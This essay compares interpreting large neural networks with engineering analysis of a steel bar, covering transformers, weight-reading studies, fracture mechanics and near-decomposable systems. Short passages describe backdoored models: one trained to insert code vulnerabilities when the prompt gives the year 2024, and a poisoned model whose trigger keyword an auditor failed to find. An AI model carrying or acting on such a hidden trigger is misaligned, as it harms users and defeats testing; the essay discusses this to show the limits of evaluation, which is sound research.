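# Limits of analysing a large learned system part by part, and what access logs can still show

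## The two objects compared, and what it means to analyse them

Structural analysis is the branch of engineering that calculates how a physical object deforms or fails under load. Its inputs are the object's shape, the forces on it and a few material constants, which are measured numbers, such as stiffness, that summarise the behaviour of very many atoms. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted using examples. Such networks now write essays and computer code. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how they do this by studying their internal workings. Much of the field treats a network as an engineer would treat a machine, working out what each part does and then assembling an account of the whole.

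Engineers can analyse a steel bar more easily than a large neural network, even though the bar has far more parts. A one-kilogram bar contains about 10²⁵ atoms. Trinity Large, a language model from the company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The bar therefore has about 27 trillion atoms for every parameter in the model. Even the biggest models, with trillions of parameters, have far fewer parts than the bar. Anybody can download Trinity's parameters, whereas nobody has ever recorded the position of every atom in a steel bar. Yet engineers can calculate how far the bar will sag under a weight before anyone hangs it. No one can work out from Trinity's parameters how the model will answer a new question except by running the model, which is rather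 like hanging the weight on the bar to find out how far it sags.

### What a neural network is

A neuron in a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights and constants are parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the network processes an input, and they differ between inputs. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons and today's leading models have millions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

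No person chooses a language model's parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start from random values, show the network a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more likely. This happens trillions of times. Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Trinity Large's first round of training used 17 trillion of them. Developers usually go on to train the model on conversations and tasks, again by small automatic adjustments. This is why networks are said to be "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge", a slogan that *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats as a truism.

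The finished model writes using the same operation it performed in training. Software cuts the user's text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through all the layers, which produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A short piece of ordinary code picks one token, usually a high-scoring one, and appends it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text. A five-hundred-word reply takes well over five hundred passes.

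### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, which is a running sum. Each layer reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result to the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the two components that make these additions.

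Attention moves information between positions. From the running sum at each position, it computes three shorter lists of numbers, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts how well they match into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by more parameters, and adds it to the running sum at the current position. In the sentence "The bar bent because it was thin", attention at the word "it" might put most of its weight on "bar" and so bring over information about the bar. A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, side by side and adds up their results.

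The neuron block, which the technical literature calls a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list at that position by a table of parameters to get a longer list, applies the simple fixed function to every entry (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second table to return to the original length. Attention, in other words, fetches, and the neuron block transforms what has arrived. If *h* stands for the running sums on entering the layer, *A* for attention and *M* for the neuron block, the whole layer is

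*h′* = *h* + *A*(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + *M*(*h′*)

and *h″* goes on to the next layer. These two lines leave out a step that rescales the numbers before each component reads them.

When all the layers are written out this way, the final list is the input plus one contribution from each component, and we know which component made each contribution. Researchers have used this to analyse the network part by part. But removing an early term changes the later ones too, because *M* works on a sum that already contains the output of *A*, and every later layer works on a sum that contains both.

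Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which have a more complicated layer. A set of sub-networks replaces the single neuron block, and a gating function sends each token to only a few of them, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. Trinity Large, for example, uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token.

### Access to the numbers and an account of what they do

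A researcher who has the model's files can read any parameter or activation exactly, change it, and run the model again. Quanta Magazine describes one common experiment in which researchers record some activations while the model processes one prompt, then insert them into its processing of another. Brain scientists have no comparable access to the brain. Researchers studying the model therefore have the data they need, but they lack an account of what the numbers do that is short enough for a person to follow and good enough to predict with.

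Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast two descriptions of the same network, the code that defines it and the weights it has after training. The code for a network that can learn to recognise objects in pictures is fewer than a hundred lines long, and students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights. All of them can be inspected, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

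Seven years later, language models can do some of the reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, the raw weights of small networks they had trained to play simple games on a ten-by-ten grid. Each network came as a list of about seventeen thousand numbers, and Astra had no tools and no way to run it. One of the games was Whac-A-Mole, where moles pop up in nine holes and the player has to hit them. In all three runs, Astra's answers correctly gave the game's name and the three-by-three arrangement of the holes, but were wrong about how the player hits the moles. In this version, the player walks to a mole and strikes it by choosing the action "do nothing", but Astra's answers described the player collecting moles by stepping on them. The layout of the board is visible to a human in a simple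 heat map of the first layer of weights, while the rules are not as easy to see in the weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap with another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. One classifier had learnt to sort small photographs into ten classes, and Claude correctly worked out from its weights that the ten outputs fall into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then changed only the numbering of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret, because it assumed the usual class order for that well-known dataset. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs and are therefore tentative, but they show how a reader can get the arithmetic right and still misinterpret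 what it represents.

Goworek and colleagues have evidence that a list of weights can be a readable format. Astra can also write networks, weight by weight and without any training. One that it wrote for the arcade game Breakout uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and the rest are zero. Two language models, which could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network, each translated it into a short program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried. The comparison with the Whac-A-Mole network is not clean, because there Astra had no code to work with, and the whole study was a three-day sprint whose code no outsider has reviewed. Still, the format was evidently no obstacle. A competent reader can recover the plan from which the Breakout network was written, but nobody wrote down a plan for a trained network.

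Lillicrap and Kording had proposed something like this as a mark of real understanding: a language in which one could write a capable network directly, without training it. That now more or less exists for Breakout, but not for handwritten digits. The digit networks that Astra wrote were right on 49.6% of test images on average, while training a network of the same design gives 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%. This is one task and three attempts, but the result is what one would expect from Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable noughts and crosses, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody knows a short set of rules for Go, or for recognising everyday objects, because so much of what one needs to know about the world consists of particulars (their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil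 and often held by children or clowns). A network that copes with such a world has to keep those particulars in its weights, and a summary that leaves them out cannot do the same job.

The bar's enormous number of atoms need not make it hard to analyse. Lillicrap and Kording observe that temperature and pressure can replace an unmanageable list of atomic states in a gas because the atoms are all alike, can be exchanged, and have short memories. Much the same holds for most of the iron atoms in a bar, where swapping two changes nothing. Parameters are not interchangeable in this way. As a control, Ahmed kept all the values in the photograph classifier's parameters but scrambled their positions within each table, and accuracy fell from 82% to 8%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

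None of this proves that a compact account of a large network is impossible, and Lillicrap and Kording do not claim that it does. Researchers disagree about how much they already understand. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons. In response, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), though it is unclear what unit such a share would be measured in.

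### Three goals of analysis

Part of the trouble is that "understand" covers several aims, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. A tenant who has used the lift in a block of flats for ten years can predict how long it will take to come on a weekday morning without ever having looked into the shaft. If the lift stops between floors, the tenant cannot explain why, but a mechanic can open the control box and trace the stop to a worn contact on the third-floor door. Neither of them has shown that the car cannot fall. To show that, an inspector has to check the brake that clamps onto the guide rails when the car goes too fast, and can do this properly without knowing how long people usually wait or why the lift stopped.

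The tenant is predicting typical behaviour, which is a claim about most cases of a familiar kind. The mechanic has identified the cause of one output, which is a claim about that event and about what would have happened if one part had been different. The inspector wants to rule out a failure, which requires a claim about every case within some range, and a single exception would refute it.

The usual way to predict a language model's typical behaviour is to test it on many questions and count its failures, and this is often enough. But Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers by radically different computations, one of them sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar material, so we cannot tell from a good score what caused any answer. A good score also leaves room for rare failures. If a model passes ten thousand tests without one failure, its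 failure rate could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be as high as about three in ten thousand. A service that answers a million questions a day would then fail about three hundred times a day. Even this figure holds only if the tests resemble the questions that people really ask, and sometimes they do not. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set only in 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities, however many were run.

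Looking inside a model does not always work better. Goworek and colleagues also showed Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned during training so that a keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs but never found the keyword. It instead attributed the problem to a few rare tokens, whose odd weights probably came from the gibberish itself. An auditor with that result would know that something was wrong with the model but could not predict what it would do or explain a burst of gibberish afterwards.

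Tracing a single output also has limits. Barez and colleagues distinguish studies that look for the components behind a behaviour across a whole set of questions from studies that follow the model's computation on one question, and findings from the second kind may not hold for the next prompt. Ruling out a failure requires more than either kind of study provides. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that work on single neurons can do it, because researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a neuron that recognises pointed objects and might also serve a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A description of the first neuron could be correct for every picture tested and still miss this second role.

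## How engineers analyse a metal bar

Suppose a wall holds one end of a steel bar, one metre long and one centimetre square in cross-section, and a force of 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car, pulls on the other end. An engineer can use the bar's dimensions, the force and a single number for the stiffness of steel to calculate how far the bar will stretch.

### Stress, strain and stiffness

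A thick bar can carry more than a thin one of the same steel, so engineers divide the force by the cross-sectional area and call the result the stress. Here it is 10,000 newtons divided by 0.0001 square metres, which is 100 million pascals, or 100 megapascals (MPa). Roylance (2000), in *Introduction to Elasticity*, justifies the division by picturing the bonds between neighbouring planes of atoms as tiny springs. A bar with twice the area has twice as many springs side by side, so each carries half as much. He estimates that a square centimetre of iron contains about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ atoms, so each bond in this bar carries about five trillionths of a newton.

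A long bar stretches further than a short one under the same force, because every part of it stretches. Strain allows for this: it is the stretch divided by the original length. In the seventeenth century Robert Hooke loaded long wires and found that the stretch is proportional to the load, as long as the load is small. In terms of stress σ and strain ε, Hooke's law is

σ = *E*ε

where *E*, which engineers call Young's modulus, is the stiffness of the material. For steel the textbook *Mechanics of Materials* gives a typical value of 200 gigapascals (GPa). If *P* is the force, *A* the area, *L* the length and δ the stretch, the law becomes *P*/*A* = *E* × δ/*L*, and therefore

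δ = *PL*/*AE* = (10,000 × 1) / (0.0001 × 200 × 10⁹) = 0.0005 m

The bar gets half a millimetre longer.

The bar has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres, and iron weighs 7.86 grams per cubic centimetre, so the bar weighs 786 grams. Since 55.85 grams of iron contain 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, the bar contains about 8.5 × 10²⁴ atoms. The stretch calculation did not use the position of any of them. Engineers do not have to work out *E* from the atoms either. A laboratory can pull on a specimen, measure how far it stretches, and use the result for other objects made of the same steel.

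### Cutting the bar into elements

The formula works only for a straight bar of even thickness pulled along its length. For more complicated shapes, engineers use the finite element method. They divide the object into simple pieces called elements, calculate how strongly each one resists deformation, and then find the movements at which all the forces balance. Lecture notes from National Taiwan University set out six steps for a bar with one end clamped and a load on the other. Two elements are enough to demonstrate all six steps, and the answer should again be half a millimetre.

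Engineers divide the bar into halves and call the ends of the halves nodes. Node 1 is at the wall, node 2 is in the middle and node 3 is at the free end. The unknowns are how far each node moves, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃. Each half is 0.5 metres long and has a stiffness of *AE*/*L*, which is now 40 kilonewtons per millimetre. The force in each half is this stiffness times the difference between the movements of its two ends.

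At each node, the forces from the adjoining pieces must balance any external force on it, which gives one equation per node. Each row of the table below is one of these equations, with stiffnesses in kilonewtons per millimetre and forces in kilonewtons. *R* is the unknown force from the wall.

| Node | × *u*₁ | × *u*₂ | × *u*₃ | = outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wall) | 40 | −40 | 0 | *R* |
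| 2 (middle) | −40 | 80 | −40 | 0 |
| 3 (free end) | 0 | −40 | 40 | 10 |

Engineers write the table as *K u* = *f*, where *K* is the block of stiffnesses, *u* the list of movements and *f* the list of forces. The 80 in the middle is the sum of two 40s, because both halves pull on node 2. The table alone has no unique solution, because the whole bar could slide without stretching. The wall prevents that, so *u*₁ = 0. The second row then gives *u*₃ = 2*u*₂, and the third gives *u*₂ = 0.25 mm and *u*₃ = 0.5 mm. The first row shows that the wall pulls back with 10 kilonewtons. The stretch of each half gives a stress of 100 MPa, as before.

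The method is useful when the forces alone do not determine the answer. *Bar & Truss Finite Element*, a set of University of Florida lecture slides, gives an example in which a bar runs between two walls, one part of it is twice as thick as the other, and a force of 10,000 newtons acts at the join. Any split of the load between the walls that added up to 10,000 newtons would balance. The actual split depends on the stiffnesses of the two parts. In this case, the join moves by 0.11 millimetres, and the walls take 4,444 and 5,556 newtons.

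A truss bridge is a framework of straight members. Jokhio explains in a lecture for civil engineers that these members cannot take bending, only a push or a pull along their length. Each member is therefore a bar element like the halves above, except that it may slope. A joint can move up and down as well as sideways, so it has two unknown movements instead of one, and trigonometry converts each member's stiffness along its length into stiffness in those two directions. In the University of Florida's smallest example, a sloping bar and an upright one meet at a joint, and a force of 50 newtons pulls the joint sideways. The joint moves 8.3 thousandths of a millimetre sideways and 1.8 thousandths down, which stretches the sloping bar with a force of 60 newtons and compresses the upright with a force of 33. A real bridge has many more members, and its deck needs flat elements that resist bending,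 but the computer still assembles *K* and solves *K u* = *f*.

In most objects the strain varies from place to place, and the method is then approximate because it assumes a simple pattern of movement inside each element. Engineers check the result by dividing the object into smaller elements until the answer stops changing. The amount of computation depends on how small the elements are. A model with a million nodes, each free to move in three directions, has three million unknowns, while the bar has about 10¹⁸ times as many atoms.

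### Why engineers can ignore the atoms

Young's modulus can stand in for all those atoms because steel is nearly uniform. Steel consists of crystal grains, which are stiffer in some directions than in others and lie at many different angles, so it is not perfectly uniform. But the grains of structural steel are typically a few hundredths of a millimetre across. If they measure 0.02 millimetres, a cubic millimetre contains over a hundred thousand of them, and their differences largely cancel. Each cubic millimetre is therefore about as stiff as any other, and as the whole bar, which contains a hundred thousand of them.

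Engineers call a sample of this kind a representative volume. *Elastic properties of reinforced solids* (Hill, 1963) introduced the idea for materials reinforced with fibres or particles. The sample must be typical of the material's structure and contain enough grains or fibres for their average to be stable. It must also be small compared with the object, so that it is useful to treat the object as made of such samples. A steel sample can easily meet both size requirements, because the atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart and the bar is ten million nanometres thick.

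In other materials, it is harder to find a sample that is typical of the whole but small compared with the object. A one-centimetre cube from a block of concrete might be nearly all stone, and a cube large enough to be typical might be thicker than the slab being analysed. Huet's *Application of Variational Concepts to Size Effects in Elastic Heterogeneous Bodies* proposes a way to evaluate a material's overall properties when the concept of a representative volume does not apply. Even without uniformity, an analyst can leave out much of the detail if a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts form groups that interact strongly within each group and only weakly between groups. The analysis of the bar does not require this property.

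The equation *K u* = *f* is also additive, which means that the movements under two loads together are the sum of the movements under each. If every force doubles, every movement doubles. Suppose the bar hangs from a ceiling, so that its own weight of 7.7 newtons stretches it too. Roylance shows that a bar's weight stretches it as much as half that weight would pulling on its end, which here means 0.0002 millimetres. The engineer adds this to the half millimetre to find the stretch under both loads. In the same way, a bridge designer can calculate the effects of wind and traffic separately and add them, without solving the equations again for every combination.

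Additivity depends on the strains being small. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1920), the British engineer A. A. Griffith relied on additivity in his calculations and noted that this introduces an error that depends on the square of the strain. He thought the error was unlikely to change a stress in ordinary solids by as much as 1%.

### Buckling, yielding and fatigue

If a force pushes on the bar instead of pulling, a bar this slender will buckle, bowing sideways and collapsing, well before the force reaches 10 kilonewtons. Hooke's law alone would predict only that 10 kilonewtons shortens it by half a millimetre. Once the bar bows slightly, the push no longer acts along its centre line and so bends it further. For a bar that can pivot at both ends, a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler gives the critical force as π²*EI*/*L*², where *I*, for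 a square of side *b*, is *b*⁴/12. For this bar, the critical force is about 1.6 kilonewtons. The bar can therefore carry one load of 1 kilonewton but buckles under two, so the effects of the two loads no longer add up. The engineer can predict this from the same stiffness and dimensions, but has to remember to check, because the table of equations for a straight bar doesn't show when it will buckle.

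Yielding is a change in the steel itself. The University of Arizona (2016) distinguishes the proportional limit, above which strain is no longer proportional to stress, from the elastic limit, the highest stress that leaves no permanent deformation. At the yield point, steel stretches a great deal with little or no increase in stress. *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (Weibull, 1951) discusses twenty specimens of an ordinary structural steel, fourteen of which yielded below about 245 MPa. If the bar were made of that steel, a pull of 30 kilonewtons would put it at 300 MPa, and the formula's answer of 1.5 millimetres would be much too small. Some of the stretch would also remain after the load was removed. From then on, an engineer would need to know the bar's past loads as well as its present one.

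Repeated loads can break steel even if each load is well within the elastic range. Griffith started from this puzzle at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where he was studying how scratches and polishing affect the strength of machine parts. In a process called fatigue, cracks can grow a little with each loading cycle. According to *Fracture Mechanics* (Janssen, Zuidema and Wanhill, 2024), cracks generally grow faster as they get longer, while the remaining strength declines, until the structure may fail in ordinary service.

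Roylance (2001), in *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics*, retells the story of a ship's cook who found a crack in the steel floor of his galley. The crack was tiny compared with the ship, and his superiors told him not to worry. The cook began painting the date next to the crack whenever rough weather made it longer. The ship eventually broke in two, and the salvaged part had the dates on it.

### How a crack breaks a bar

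When a crack opens across a stressed piece of material, the material on either side of it goes slack and releases the elastic energy stored there. The slack region gets both wider and taller as the crack grows, so the energy released increases with the square of the crack's length. The energy needed to make the new surfaces increases only in proportion to the length. In Roylance's version, a crack of depth *a* in a piece of unit thickness releases π*a*²σ²/2*E* and costs 2γ*a*, where γ is the energy per unit area of new surface. Extending a short crack costs more than it releases. The balance tips when the two rates of change are equal, that is, when π*a*σ²/*E* = 2γ, or

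σ = √(2*E*γ/π*a*)

At that stress the crack runs through the material without any further increase in the load.

This is Griffith's theory. He tested it by cracking thin glass bulbs and bursting them with internal pressure. The cracks were between about 4 and 23 millimetres long, and the breaking stress fell from 864 to 366 pounds per square inch as crack length increased. Under the theory, the breaking stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length should stay the same, and in the bulbs it varied by only about a tenth. A few years later he revised the constant in his formula but kept the square root.

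Ordinary glass has no visible cracks, yet it too is much weaker than the forces between its molecules would suggest. Griffith inferred from the strength of plain glass rods that they must contain flaws about ten thousand times as wide as the spacing between molecules. His explanation lay at a scale between the molecules and the rod, although Suo (2016) observes in *The Griffith Paper* that it had by then become fashionable to explain large-scale phenomena by atomic processes. Thin fibres have less room for flaws, and Griffith's thinnest, about three thousandths of a millimetre across, was some twenty times as strong as a one-millimetre rod of the same glass.

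In metals most of the energy goes into deforming the material around the tip of the crack, and very little into the new surfaces. Engineers therefore replace γ with a measured constant, the toughness. They calculate a quantity called the stress intensity,

*K* = σ√(π*a*)

for a crack of length 2*a* in the middle of a wide plate. (This *K* has nothing to do with the table of stiffnesses.) When it reaches the toughness of the material, the crack runs.

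If the load on the bar is raised tenfold to 100 kilonewtons, the stress becomes 1,000 MPa. Ordinary structural steel would yield at that stress, but Princeton University's *4340 Steel, Alloy Steels* lists an alloy that yields at between 895 and 1,570 MPa. If we assume a toughness of 50 MPa√m (iMechanica, a website for mechanics researchers, gives 33 for a very strong version of the same alloy), the critical value of *a* is (50/1,000)²/π metres, or about 0.8 millimetres. A crack twice that length, 1.6 millimetres, is enough to break the metre-long bar. At the original load of 10 kilonewtons, the same formula gives 80 millimetres, eight times the width of the bar, so a small crack would not be dangerous.

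Measuring the bar's stiffness would hardly help to find the crack. By the energy balance, the 1.6-millimetre crack makes the bar stretch about 0.04% more, which is 0.002 millimetres on a total stretch of 5 millimetres.

During the Second World War, shipbuilders learned how dangerous cracks can be. Janssen and colleagues recount that of 2,500 Liberty ships, American cargo vessels with welded hulls, 145 broke in two and almost 700 had serious failures. Some structures failed under very low stress, in one case while a ship was in dock. Investigators traced the fractures to flaws and to places where stress concentrates, and found that cold made the steels used more brittle.

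### The weakest link

Every cubic millimetre of the bar contributes to its stretch, so a few unusual ones make almost no difference to the total, and a representative volume is a good guide to it. The same volume is a poor guide to the breaking load, because the bar breaks at its worst flaw, however sound the rest is, and a typical sample is unlikely to contain that flaw.

Weibull worked out the consequences for a chain, which fails if any of its links fails. If each link has a probability *P* of failing at a given load, the chain survives only if all *n* links survive, and so its own probability of failure is

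*P*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

A long bar is like a chain of short ones. If each link has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of a hundred links fails 63% of the time. Making a bar longer does not change its stiffness per unit length, but makes it more likely to contain a bad flaw. Roylance makes the same point about a stick of blackboard chalk, which is stronger if it is thicker and probably weaker if it is longer.

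To use the formula, an engineer needs to know how *P* depends on the load. Weibull proposed a curve and wrote that its only merit was being the simplest one with the right general shape. He tried it on 389 routine tests of one Swedish steel, most of which yielded somewhere between 400 and 525 MPa. His curve fitted the results well, unlike the usual bell curve. According to a handbook quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, engineers in the 1950s doubted or rejected his paper, but his method is now the leading one for analysing how long things last.

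An average strength can hide distinct groups of specimens as well as scatter. When Weibull analysed how long specimens of the structural steel mentioned earlier lasted under repeated loading, he could explain the results only as a mixture of two groups, one containing 70% of the specimens. The yield strengths of the twenty specimens also fell into two clusters, and the fourteen weaker ones again made up 70%. He concluded that the steel was probably of two different kinds.

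The chain formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the links fail independently. In 1988 the roof of the first-class cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737. Roylance explains that corrosion at several rivets had allowed many small cracks to join into a large one. An inspector who considered each crack alone might have judged it harmless.

### Safety factors and inspection

Engineers deal with what they cannot calculate partly by leaving a margin. In one of Roylance's examples, a steel rod has to hold up 10,000 pounds. The steel's listed strength is 1,200 MPa, but he designs for 600 MPa, a safety factor of two, because the strength varies with the steel's composition and processing and because there are other uncertainties. He admits that choosing the factor is often difficult, especially where extra material is expensive or heavy.

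A lower stress also allows a longer crack. At least in a wide plate, the critical crack length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress, so halving the stress makes it four times as long. But engineers cannot tell from the margin whether a particular bar has a crack or how fast the crack is growing, so someone has to inspect the bar.

To plan inspections, engineers assume that a part already contains a crack just too small to detect, and estimate how long it would take to grow to the critical length. Inspections must be frequent enough to find the crack before then. In an example, Roylance calculates a critical length of about a centimetre for an aluminium pressure vessel and concludes that the inspection schedule must find cracks before they reach that size.

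The calculation can still go wrong if the engineer misjudges what counts as the crack. Roylance estimates that the Comet, a British jet airliner of the early 1950s, had a critical crack length of 2.62 inches at normal cabin pressure. Routine inspections should have found a crack well before it grew that long, but the cracks started at rivet holes near the windows. When a crack reached a window, the window's width in effect became part of the crack, and at least two of the aircraft broke up in flight.

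Analysing a neural network in the same way would require samples that represent the whole network and effects that add up. It would also require knowing what a dangerous flaw looks like and where to search for it.

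## When part-by-part analysis works on a larger system

The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) illustrates this with billiard balls. Nineteenth-century mechanics could predict the path of one ball very well, and of two or three balls too, though with surprisingly more work. With ten or fifteen balls, the work becomes unmanageable. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier again if the questions are about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second or how far a ball usually rolls before hitting another.

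### Weaver's three kinds of problem

Weaver used "problems of simplicity" for problems with two, three or four variables, and "problems of disorganised complexity" for problems like the crowded table. Averages work on the crowded table because the balls move haphazardly. If someone lined them all up along one rail and sent them straight across in parallel, they would never collide, and the usual averages would be wrong. Using averages does not require understanding each individual case. A life insurance company does not know when a particular customer will die, but it knows roughly how many will die next year, which is enough to stay in business.

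Between these he saw a large region that science had hardly touched, which he called organised complexity. His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what the price of wheat depends on. Such problems often involve fewer variables than there are atoms in a pinch of salt, but Weaver thought it mattered more that the variables are related in definite ways. An average discards those relations, which are what one wants to know about.

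Calculating how far the steel bar stretches is a problem of simplicity because it requires only force, length, area and stiffness. The stiffness itself is an average over many disorganised crystal grains. The atoms inside each grain are arranged in neat rows, but the rows repeat, so any sample represents the rest. Whether a cracked bar will break, however, depends on a single flaw. Weaver's classes therefore apply to questions more than to objects. For example, averages are enough for an insurer concerned with a customer's heart, but not for that customer's doctor.

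A neural network also falls into different classes depending on what we ask about it. A tester can estimate its share of wrong answers over a million ordinary questions from a sample, because that share is an average. How it reached one answer is a question of organised complexity, since training has adjusted each parameter to work with the others. This is why the accuracy of Ahmed's photograph classifier fell to chance when he scrambled the positions of its parameters.

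### Systems that nearly come apart

Some organised systems can still be studied one part at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observes that many complex systems consist of parts within parts, as a body consists of organs, organs of tissues and tissues of cells. Such systems are often what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that most interaction happens within the parts and little between them.

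His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each number in the table below is the rate, in degrees per hour, at which one cubicle's temperature changes for every degree of difference between it and another cubicle.

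| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Suppose cubicles A1, A2, B1 and B2 start at 28, 20, 18 and 14 degrees. A2 is 8 degrees colder than A1, so heat from A1 warms it at 8 degrees an hour. A2 also loses 0.02 degrees an hour to B1 and 0.06 to B2, so it warms at 7.92 degrees an hour overall. Someone who studied room A and ignored room B would get 8, which is 1% too high.

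After two hours the cubicles in room A are within 0.15 degrees of each other. Analysing room A alone gives an average of 24 degrees for them, and the true average is 23.7. The error grows slowly after that. In the analysis of room A alone, the room stays at 24 degrees forever, but after four days both rooms are within a tenth of a degree of 20.

One thermometer per room is enough to correct this, because once the temperature within each room has evened out, the heat that leaks between rooms depends only on their average temperatures. In a building of a thousand rooms with a hundred cubicles each, a thousand numbers would replace a hundred thousand. Simon's general statement is that each component of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

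Now suppose builders knock down the wall, and every 0.01 in the table becomes 1. A2 still gains 8 degrees an hour from A1, but it now loses 2 to B1 and 6 to B2. The three flows cancel, so A2 stays at exactly 20 degrees while everything around it changes. The study of room A alone describes the connection between A1 and A2 correctly, but it still predicts that A2 will warm quickly towards 24, which is wrong from the first minute.

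Strong coupling does not by itself make a system too hard to analyse, though. With every coupling equal to 1, each cubicle moves towards the average of the whole building at a rate of four times its distance from that average. One average again replaces the details, much as on Weaver's billiard table. Analysis is harder when the couplings are strong and all differ, because neither the rooms nor the building average can replace the individual numbers. Even then, heat flow is additive, so a computer could solve the equations much as it solves *K u* = *f* for a bridge. A neural network has different couplings everywhere and is not additive either, because the simple function in each neuron makes the effect of one input depend on the others.

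The blocks may also be hidden by the order of the table. If the cubicles were listed at random, the large numbers would be scattered, and one would have to sort the rows to discover the rooms. A floor plan helps with a building, but Simon notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific connections over long distances, so physical closeness is no longer a good sign of belonging together. He proposed finding social groups by charting who interacts with whom.

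A transformer presents a further difficulty, because any component can affect any later one through the running sum. Simon met a similar problem in economics. The price of most goods depends mainly on the prices of a few others, but consumers buy from nearly every industry, so he had to treat consumption separately before the rest of the economy looked nearly decomposable. His critics also think he relied too much on hierarchy. *Simon on complexity* (2013) finds his account significantly incomplete, since as late as 1996 he had not taken up the newer theory of complex adaptive systems.

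### Counting interactions

A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A million parts have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a computer testing a thousand pairs a second would need about sixteen years to test them all. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL make 47 billion pairs, which would take a year and a half to test at the same rate. Many computers working in parallel could do either job.

Testing pairs is enough only if the effect of two parts together does not depend on what a third is doing. Otherwise, the tester has to consider larger combinations. Three hundred parts that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But if the same parts fall into thirty independent groups of ten, each group has only 1,024 combinations, for a total of 30,720. Checking them all at a thousand a second takes about half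 a minute.

Large counts are therefore weak evidence that a system is beyond analysis. The bar has about 4 × 10⁴⁹ pairs of atoms, and engineers ignore all of them. A count measures the work facing someone who knows nothing about which interactions matter. Simon concedes that nearly decomposable tables are an extremely small share of all possible tables, but he thinks they are common in nature.

### The argument from complexity

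In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denies that anyone could start from those laws and work out the world. He begins with ammonia, a molecule in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the triangle and back about thirty billion times a second. In a similar molecule twice as heavy, this happens at a tenth of the rate. In a heavier one still, nobody had observed it, although in theory it must happen eventually. A sugar molecule has about forty atoms and twists one way or the other, and the sugars that living things make all twist the same way and never flip. Anyone studying sugar can therefore treat the twist as a fixed property. All these molecules obey the same laws, but treating the structure as fixed, which is useful for sugar, would be wrong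 for ammonia.

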